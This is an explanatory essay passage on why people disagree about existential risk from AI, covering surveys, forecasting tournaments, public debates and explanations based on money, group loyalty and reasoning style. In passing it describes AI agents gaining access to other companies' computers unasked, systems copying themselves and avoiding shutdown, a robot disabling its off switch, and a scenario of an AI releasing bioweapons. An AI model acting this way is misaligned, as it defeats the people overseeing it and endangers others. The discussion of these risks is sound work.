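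A weak correlation is not enough to support Field's reasoning that sceptics are sceptical because they don't know AI safety. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that worried people are worried because they don't know how AI works, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a much larger sample, and its results suggest that studying the subject makes a modest difference at most. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about machines smarter than humans gave risk estimates that were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. This comparison has the same weakness as Field's, because the people who thought most about the subject chose to do so. But if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the gap would probably be larger.

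The best way to test whether learning the argument changes people's minds would be to teach it to people chosen at random. Field tried a small version of this. He gave each respondent one of four short readings: Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing, and opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

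Field suggests that people's worldviews resist change and that readers may have been defensive. His experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large effect, since only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each passage. Joy's essay is mostly about technologies other than AI, and each reading took less than five minutes, which is little time to change a view someone may have held for years.

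## When the two sides argue with each other, does either change its mind?

Field's respondents spent less than five minutes on a reading before he asked for their opinions again. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has run two studies in which people who disagreed about AI argued for weeks or months. FRI recorded how their probability estimates changed.

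### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI and others in nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group. Next they joined a mixed team, and finally they read what another mixed team had written. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

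These were the median estimates at the end. The experts' figures for AI come from the AI specialists only.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Anything kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

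The groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe from any cause, but by a factor of almost eight for extinction from AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it had no good explanation for why months of discussion had changed either group's views so little. Ezra Karger, its research director, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the figures were still a useful reference point. Someone entering the debate can now say whether they are more or less worried than each group, and why.

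One possible explanation was that the right people hadn't argued for long enough. The tournament covered many dangers, so participants gave AI only part of their attention, and many of the experts didn't work on AI.

### Eleven against eleven

FRI tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Eleven participants were AI experts who were worried about the technology, and the other eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

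In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median worried participant began by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussion may have had little to do with even these small changes, since many participants did not attribute theirs to anything the other side had said.

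The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views stayed so far apart. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that disagreement about AI risk isn't caused by a lack of information or of exposure to the opposing view. That is a fair conclusion about these 22 people, who had volunteered to spend weeks on the question, but it may not hold for an AI researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

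FRI also asked the participants for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would take such a demonstration more seriously than any theoretical argument. If years passed without one, the worried group would become less worried. Yet FRI expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

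Some arithmetic shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. It should raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 0.36%, which triples the estimate but still leaves the sceptic looking unmoved. Five independent, equally strong pieces of evidence would raise it to about 23%. So a sceptic who responds to evidence exactly as they should may need to see several incidents before they agree with a proponent.

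The attack on Hugging Face provides some of this evidence, since agents gained access to other companies' computers without anyone asking them to. It doesn't fully answer FRI's question, which is also about whether a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

### What the two groups disagreed about

The sceptics in this study also expected powerful AI. Their median estimate was 90% that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, compared with 88% for the worried group. But some sceptics thought that a machine would also need physical abilities to do great harm, or that people would still be needed for a long list of awkward tasks.

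The groups differed much more about how quickly such machines would dominate. FRI asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

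When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or human well-being as well as extinction, most of the disagreement disappeared. The worried group gave a 40% chance of such an outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises this finding. The sceptics' answers to the two questions are consistent, because the questions describe different outcomes. Many sceptics evidently think that AI could go badly wrong but that people will have centuries to deal with it.

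FRI concluded that part of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that people adapt. The worried participants thought that a new kind of intelligence made history a poor guide. Arguments about neural networks seem unlikely to change either side's mind about this.

Short-term forecasts can at least show which side has the better record. FRI reviewed the tournament's predictions in September 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred. The AI experts did better, at about 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely by then and experts 8.6%.

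This counts against the superforecasters' assumption that change will be slow. It doesn't test their other reasons for expecting humanity to survive, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

### Three tests for a public argument

People who argue in public rarely record their probabilities before and after, but we can still judge the argument by asking three questions. Did each side state the other's argument in a way the other would accept? Did it answer the strongest version of that argument? Did anyone change a claim? FRI's participants did well on the first question and poorly on the last. The 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell did fairly well on both, since each side conceded something.

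Hawkins discussed *A Thousand Brains* with Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster trained in neuroscience, in July 2021. Harris had been warning about AI since at least 2016, when he compared the danger to the way people destroy ants without a thought, though they don't hate them, when the ants get in the way of something they want to build. If the comparison holds, a machine could be dangerous without wanting power. Hawkins argues that machines will have no motives unless someone supplies them, but this only partly answers Harris, whose worry applies to any machine with a job to do. Both men have kept their positions since that conversation.

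The best-known formal debate was the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won because Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains support.

It is hard to tell from a net change of three points how many people changed their minds. Three in every hundred might have moved from yes to no, or thirteen might have done so while ten moved from no to yes. The motion was also ambiguous. "Poses an existential threat" can mean that a catastrophe is possible or likely enough to worry about, and LeCun and Mitchell could accept the first while denying the second. None of the four speakers has since changed sides.

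### Ng asks around

Andrew Ng tried harder than most sceptics to find out what proponents think. In *Existential risk I don't get it*, a 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers, he doubted that AI could cause extinction but felt a responsibility to keep an open mind, partly because he respected some people who disagreed with him. He then talked to several of them, including Hinton and Bengio.

The conversations produced some agreement. Ng and Hinton agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks of AI, as climate scientists had on the risks of climate change. They also agreed that language models understand the world to some degree. Ng and Bengio agreed that people should describe concrete scenarios in which AI could do serious harm.

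But when Ng reported what he had learned, he was no closer to accepting the standard case. He had heard that a malicious person might use AI to make a biological weapon, and that AI might wipe people out by accident, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments vague. He said he couldn't prove that AI would never cause extinction, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth would never attract hostile aliens.

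Ng's complaint is a reasonable response to what he says he heard, but it doesn't address the strongest version of the argument. By then, Carlsmith had set out his premises with a probability for each, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had explained how training could produce the wrong goals. An objection to one of those steps would have been more useful to both sides than the comparison with aliens.

Later in 2023, Ng gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. He couldn't get it to use the command. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the paper-clip story, in which a machine takes one instruction literally and ignores everything else. But proponents mostly worry about more capable systems whose goals come from training, and one model's refusal is weak evidence about those.

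By December 2025, Andrew Ng had turned from the arguments to the people who make them. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he set out to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. He may be right about their psychology, but such an explanation makes sense only after someone has shown that they are wrong.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker has argued with proponents since *Enlightenment Now* came out in 2018, and they have complained throughout that he attacks positions nobody holds. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes the writer Phil Torres, who accused the chapter of fighting "a small village of straw men". After Pinker's 2022 exchange with Aaronson, readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* made a more specific complaint. One, a great admirer of Pinker's books, was sad that he had debated AI for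 years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

Ignorance of the argument probably doesn't explain Pinker's position, because Russell had debated him on a podcast in 2020. Pinker thinks its proponents are the ones ignoring relevant knowledge. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described their discussions as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and AI as it really is. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and add one doubtful step after another.

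On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to the links listed under Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker declined six days later, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and depend on who buys a ticket. He thought a bet should be about a checkable prediction, not which speaker an audience prefers. The small swing on an ambiguous motion in the Munk Debate supports his view.

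Pinker's open letter made four arguments. One restated his view that intelligence is a collection of gadgets and that learning about the world takes experiments. He also objected that stories such as the paper-clip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家.

Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated language models and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. If companies are reckless, his earlier reassurance is weaker, because it relied on sensible people testing a machine before giving it power.

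Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had never wanted one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him squirm. He then went through the four arguments in order.

He answers the first by saying that successive GPT models will eventually surpass people. That is a good reply to the claim that nobody can rank AI systems by intelligence, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments.

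Pinker and Alexander both misrepresented the other side. In summarizing the standard case, Pinker described superintelligence as "consisting of perfect omniscience", a claim that few proponents would accept and that the argument doesn't depend on. Alexander quoted only the half of Pinker's 2023 remark about ChatGPT that now looks wrong.

Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI system releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker can fairly hold Alexander to this scenario, since Alexander and his co-authors presented it as a forecast. But the general argument behind a forecast can be right even if the details are wrong, so someone who finds the drones ridiculous still has to say which of Carlsmith's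 premises is false.

Pinker also says that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", though he adds that their median dates were later. But 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. A reader could easily conclude that the authors had forecast extinction for the coming year.

In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reviews both letters in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and thinks the disagreement is narrower than its length suggests. She says both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. By her account, Pinker sees AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against a catastrophe, and Alexander replies that people will hand over control themselves. Alexander also argues that AI can have goals its builders never intended. These replies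 do address the premises, and they resemble the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues and of Russell.

Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate of the probability of extinction as one of several "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith would partly agree, since he admitted that his own estimate varied with his mood. But the same objection applies to low estimates, and a person who declines to give a number still has to decide how much effort the danger deserves.

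Pinker was still making his case on 27 November, when he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast. The episode's description, Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, includes the question of whether greater intelligence comes with "a desire for power". After eight years, the question is still about instinct, whereas proponents argue that an AI would seek power as a means to its other goals. To address that argument, Pinker could fairly reply that instrumental convergence has serious critics, such as Thorstad.

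At least one person has moved toward Pinker's view after talking with him. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania says that conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views on AI risk considerably. He already knew both men and considered them two of the smartest people who reject the standard case. He might have moved the other way if his friends had included Russell and Bengio.

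### Do proponents answer their critics?

Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* is one of the broadest attempts to answer the other side. It replies to people who think that AGI is impossible or centuries away, that a superintelligent machine would be kind, that companies will naturally build safe products, that China makes a slowdown pointless, or that open models are the best protection. Bengio also answers the charge that worrying about extinction is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an enormous loss justifies any precaution, however unlikely the loss. He replies that nobody has shown the probability of extinction to be tiny.

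People do hold most of these positions, and Bengio states them recognisably, but in the versions common in interviews and on social media. Readers won't find an answer there to Grace's question of how large an error in a system's values has to be before it causes disaster.

Jenner and Treutlein did reply to Grace point by point. But Grace is an unusual critic, because she runs a group that studies AI risk and wrote her objections partly to find gaps in an argument she takes seriously. People may find it easier to answer a colleague like her than an opponent.

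Thorstad has had a more mixed reception. Open Philanthropy asked him and about ten others to review Carlsmith's report, then published the reviews, some with Carlsmith's responses. Few sceptics have published their critics' work so openly. In their reviews, Soares put the risk by 2070 above 75%, while Thorstad put it below one in a million. Turner came to criticise his own work on the power-seeking theorems as severely as Thorstad did, the clearest case of a proponent withdrawing a claim. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, examined whether good ideas become harder to find so quickly that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out, which is one of Thorstad's main objections. They thought AI progress could well accelerate anyway. None of this answers Thorstad's more recent argument that an AI system which cared about people's wishes would treat an urgent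 shutdown request as evidence of danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor received the best reply. Alexander first wrote a long response to *AI as Normal Technology*. In November 2025, he and his "AI 2027" co-authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing an essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should not yet let AI control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that if AGI in a strong sense arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They mainly disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

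Alexander wrote both this essay and the letter to Pinker. When opponents have to sign one text, neither can misstate the other's view, and insults serve no purpose. The essay didn't convert anyone, but it showed readers where the two sides disagreed. Eight weeks of FRI's adversarial collaboration had also done this, while the exchange with Pinker mostly had not.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made a further effort to be fair to the safety movement, but they still reject the existential argument. In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from October 2026, they complain that people treat warnings of extinction as either true or dishonest, when the warnings could be sincere but wrong. They also accept and defend the movement's claim that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, a claim that does not involve superintelligence. A report published before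 Covid-19 put the cost of preparing adequately for pandemics at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and governments mostly ignored it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to assess because so many people reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, thought its argument depended on an intelligence explosion that it hardly defended. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered her at length and denied that the argument depends on one. He has a point, since ordinary research might be enough without an explosion. But slower progress would give people more chances to correct failures, which makes it harder to defend the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

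Some critics say they don't know which argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that people tell them their company, which works on automating jobs, will destroy the world. They wanted to respond but found no standard argument and no single text that the safety community accepts, so they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that the book relies on analogies and makes no prediction that present evidence could contradict.

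This complaint is partly fair. A sceptic who refutes one version often hears that the real argument is elsewhere. But a critic can read more than one text. Carlsmith's report doesn't claim near-certainty or rely on the comparison with evolution. Proponents could also help by saying in advance what evidence would make them less worried, as FRI's worried participants did.

### What has changed minds

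The most prominent people to change their minds did so because of what AI systems could do, not because they had lost a debate. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he had once thought machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio had known Russell's arguments for years before ChatGPT made him take them seriously. Pinker also responded to what language models could do, admitting that he had underestimated them, but he did not change his main conclusion.

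This fits what the sceptics told FRI, that a demonstration would persuade them more than theory. It may also explain why neither side has learned much from the events of 2026, since an incident persuades people only if they agree about what it demonstrates. Mounk asked Kaplan about the Hugging Face attack, the sort of evidence that might have persuaded a sceptic. Kaplan answered that extinction was "a made-up risk" and traced the idea mainly to science fiction.

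## Do money, group loyalty or habits of reasoning explain who rejects the argument?

Ng is one of many people who have tried to explain their opponents' beliefs. LeCun told Forlini that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks the danger is real, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that people find it very hard to accept that AI may be unsafe when their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing it.

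Showing that someone has a motive to make an argument does not refute it. Russell's coffee robot would have the same reason to disable its off switch no matter who paid Russell. Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something, because they affect how much we learn from hearing it.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the head of a chip company would publicly call AI safe if she believed it was, and an 80% chance if she didn't. Her reassurance multiplies the odds that she believes AI is safe by only about 1.2 (0.95 divided by 0.80). A warning from her would multiply the odds that she thinks it is dangerous by 4 (0.20 divided by 0.05). By the same reasoning, we would learn more from a reassurance by the head of an AI safety charity than from another warning.

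### Does money make developers sceptical?

Yampolskiy compares AI developers to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. If money influences AI developers in the same way, people who earn their living from AI should be more sceptical of the risk than people who don't, and those who leave the industry should find it easier to worry.

Some cases fit a financial explanation. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, and ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that he is trying to spread a more positive message about AI. Singal thinks nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose alarm. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. That suggests a salary can keep people quiet, but it doesn't show that his salary had shaped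 what he believed, since he attributed his change of mind to what language models could do. He was also 75, and gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

Surveys are a better guide than famous individuals, and they offer little evidence that money explains who rejects the argument. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team found much difference between researchers in industry and in universities. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more sceptical than academics, but too few of them responded for the difference to mean much. Pinker and Thorstad, who make their living in universities, are also strongly sceptical.

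The heads of the leading companies fit the money explanation worst of all. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Amodei have kept warning of the danger while raising money to build it. Coxon quit Anthropic before his equity vested, according to NDTV. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter also asked for something that could lower the value of their shares, but they are a weaker counterexample because they kept their jobs and a slowdown that applied to everyone would leave their employers in the lead.

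Yampolskiy can include such people because he says that denial of AI risk is often implicit, when people accept the science but don't act on it. By that standard, someone who signs a statement about extinction and keeps building AI is in denial. This may be a fair criticism of how the companies behave, but it makes the explanation almost impossible to test, because reassurances and warnings would both count as evidence for it.

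Yampolskiy also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. This is plausible, but Yampolskiy cites no experiment that tested it on AI researchers. The same explanation would apply to people who accept the argument, since believing that their work might save humanity presumably raises their self-worth.

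### Do warnings pay?

LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). Regulatory capture happens when the dominant companies in an industry shape its rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety audits. The audits would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. Big companies could therefore gain from the law even if they appeared to accept it reluctantly.

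If that is why companies warn, we would expect them to ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Anthropic's demand for a crackdown on developers who train their models on the output of leading ones fits this well, but its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company fits less well. A law that applied only to the largest developers would have the opposite effect to the one LeCun fears, so the details of each proposal matter more than who supports it.

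Critics disagree about whether the warnings are good for business. Bender thinks they make the product seem more impressive. LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be right, because a machine that might take over the world may attract investors and frighten everyone else. But an accusation of greed explains nothing if it applies whether the warnings make money or lose it.

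LeCun also told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded". If so, Amodei believes his own warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he gives them to make money. LeCun's concern about regulation could still be valid, since rules proposed by a sincere person can still protect big companies.

LeCun has a financial interest of his own. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). It gains if investors lose faith in language models, and probably if regulation stays light. But the company can't be the source of his opinion, because he was making much the same case against Russell in 2019. He had an interest then too, since he worked for Facebook.

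Safety researchers have financial incentives too. Much of their funding has come from people who already believe in the risk, such as the funders of Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report. A researcher there who came to think the danger negligible might have to change careers. Yampolskiy, unusually, acknowledges at the end of his paper that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field.

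Open Philanthropy, though, asked Thorstad for a review and published his estimate of less than one in a million, which it would hardly have done if funders rewarded only alarm. Ben Garfinkel's doubts are also hard to explain this way. He worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and supported the growth of AI safety as a field. Yet in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he says he would want the arguments "much more sussed out" before urging people to leave other good work for AI safety.

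Some people who accept the argument also have financial ties to companies building AI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and ABC Color reports that other donors in the effective altruism movement helped fund the creation of Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's public share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. People who want AI to slow down would then depend financially on the share price of a company building it.

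### Effective altruism and its enemies

Torres attacks effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. EA grew out of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded that group in 2009. Early effective altruists focused on causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare. Some later became longtermists, who think that protecting future generations is a moral priority, and many of those took up AI safety.

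In September 2026, after Amodei and others had called for slower AI development, officials in the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called groups linked to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that in both a small enlightened group wants to restrict everyone else for their own good.

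Critics on the left have different complaints about effective altruism. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement gives rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, and Torres calls it a cult. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, is friendlier but notes that the movement's reasoning gives little weight to keeping promises or looking after your own family. It also says that effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the danger would be in control, and that they probably sped up AI by adding to the competition.

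These criticisms may be fair, but none of them is evidence about whether a machine would resist being switched off. The Economist thinks opponents of AI safety find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk very seriously, thinks the attacks are meant to produce "negative polarization", in which people oppose an idea because they dislike those who hold it.

Singal, who discloses that he donates to EA himself, calls this the weirdo argument. One of his examples is a newspaper column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that when certain AI leaders talk about the apocalypse, it doesn't mean they have seen evidence the rest of us lack, because they come from the rationalist community, where people always talk about AI that way. This is a good reason not to assume that insiders must know something, but it doesn't answer someone who has read Carlsmith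 and finds the premises plausible.

Proponents also make personal attacks. Yampolskiy lists dozens of insults sceptics have used against safety researchers, including "luddite" and "paranoid", but he calls some sceptics "deniers" and compares the harm they do to the harm done by climate change deniers. Popular labels also group together people with different views. "Doomer" covers both people who want to ban AGI and people who are building it while putting the risk at 10%. "Accelerationist" covers people who think AGI is safe, people who think it is dangerous but want to build it first, and a few who would be glad to be replaced by it.

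People's opinions about AI only partly follow their group membership. The safety researchers in Field's survey, most of whom came from one fellowship, were far more worried than anyone else. But MacAskill, who co-founded EA, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book for moving too quickly to catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio spent decades among researchers who mostly ignored the risk, then broke with many of them. EA is also not mainly about AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years.

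A small movement also cannot account for how many people now fear AI. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Effective altruists may have helped to spread the idea, but most of those people belong to no group organized around it. Group loyalty may begin to influence some of them if worrying about AI becomes associated with one political party.

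### People choose their field

Specialists often hold the opinion that led them to specialise. In the PhilPapers surveys, most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't. The specialists may have found better arguments, but believers are probably also more inclined to study religion.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students are worried about AGI, and all 1,000 know equally little about it. If 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into safety research, the field gets 50 worried people and 5 who aren't, so 91% of it is worried before anyone has done any research. If 10% of the unworried students and 5% of the worried ones go into building AI, two thirds of the builders will be unworried, but neither majority is evidence about AI itself.

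In an early 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI questions at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems pursuing the wrong things would drastically reduce the value of the future. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, but that example shows how little such a figure proves. The choice of whom to ask can also introduce selection. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* relied partly on interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. It explains that there was no money for a representative sample and that these people would know the evidence best. Interviewing them was a reasonable way to find the best arguments, but a poor way to find out how convincing those arguments are.

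Yampolskiy would object that some opinions deserve more weight than others. He points out that most experts on AI are not experts on AI safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. But people join the field of AI safety because they are worried about AI, so counting only safety researchers as experts favors the worried view. The same problem affects his claim of a "scientific consensus" on AI risk, which he locates largely in the AI safety community. Climate scientists can point to a century of temperature records, while Yampolskiy himself grants that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist.

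He is also confident that education would persuade most sceptics, since he thinks it is difficult for a clever person to read the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. But Thorstad has read a great deal of that work and is still a sceptic. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey of the same subject, sorts sceptics' views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the views are mistaken. Ng's essay on the psychology of people who warn of extinction likewise assumes that those people are wrong.

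Yampolskiy's 2021 paper ends with a better proposal, that a jury of scientists from other fields could judge the evidence because both sides are biased. The nearest thing so far is probably FRI's group of superforecasters, most of whom had no stake in AI. They thought extinction from AI was very unlikely, contrary to what Yampolskiy expected a jury to find, but their poor forecasts of AI progress show that neutral judges can still be wrong.

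Several important people don't fit the selection explanation, which predicts that people hold their views before they join a field and keep them afterwards. Hinton and Bengio had built neural networks for decades before they became worried, and Yudkowsky set out to build superintelligence before he decided it would kill everyone. Fear doesn't reliably keep people out of the industry, either. According to Forlini, many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm. Selection also happens when people leave. Each time someone like Coxon resigns, the people who remain are on average a little less worried, even though none of them has changed their mind.

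### Engineers and philosophers

Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as evidence. In *More is different for AI*, a series of essays that began in January 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to the dangers of AI, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach imagine very advanced systems and reason about what such systems would do, using thought experiments such as Bostrom's paper-clip machine.

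The engineers and the philosophers agree that systems with the wrong objectives are a problem, the engineers because they have seen what happened with Facebook's recommendations and the philosophers because of arguments like those in Bostrom's book. They differ about what to do next. An engineer may work on self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a philosopher may expect more data to fix that and worry about situations in which people could never supply the right data. Steinhardt found that committed engineers tend to regard the philosophers as confused, while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. He thought the typical machine-learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the Philosophy approach.

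Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that people who trust observed failures will be unmoved by arguments but will change their minds when machines do something alarming. That describes Hinton and Bengio quite well, and the sceptics in FRI's study said such behaviour would persuade them. Trust in observed failures also helps to explain why the AI researchers Gates interviewed preferred technical papers to philosophical ones.

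But the two styles of reasoning don't match the two sides neatly. Thorstad, Müller and Cannon are philosophers, and they reject the standard case on philosophical grounds. Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of gadgets is at least as abstract as anything in Bostrom's work. LeCun offered a theoretical proof that language models must go wrong in long answers, which experience has since undermined. On the other side, Christiano helped to invent one of the main methods for training chatbots. He and LeCun also disagreed about the alarming behavior of agents in July 2026, which LeCun saw as bad engineering and Christiano as a rehearsal for a takeover.

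Steinhardt began closer to the engineers and ended up between the two. In *Anchor weights for ML*, he gives rough weights to the things he relies on to predict what future AI will be like. Current machine learning gets 4, the study of complex systems 3, and thought experiments 2. Evolution, the economy, human beings and three other comparisons get 1.7 combined. He says the right weights depend on the question.

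Weights like these can produce very different estimates from the same evidence. In this table, the risks are invented and the small weights left out:

| Source of evidence | Risk it suggests | Steinhardt's weights | Without thought experiments | Only thought experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 1% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Complex systems | 5% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Thought experiments | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
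| Weighted average | | 13% | 2.7% | 50% |

All three people in the table accept the same facts, and none of them is greedy, ignorant or loyal to a faction. More facts of the same kind might not lead them to agree. They would have to discuss how far to trust a thought experiment.

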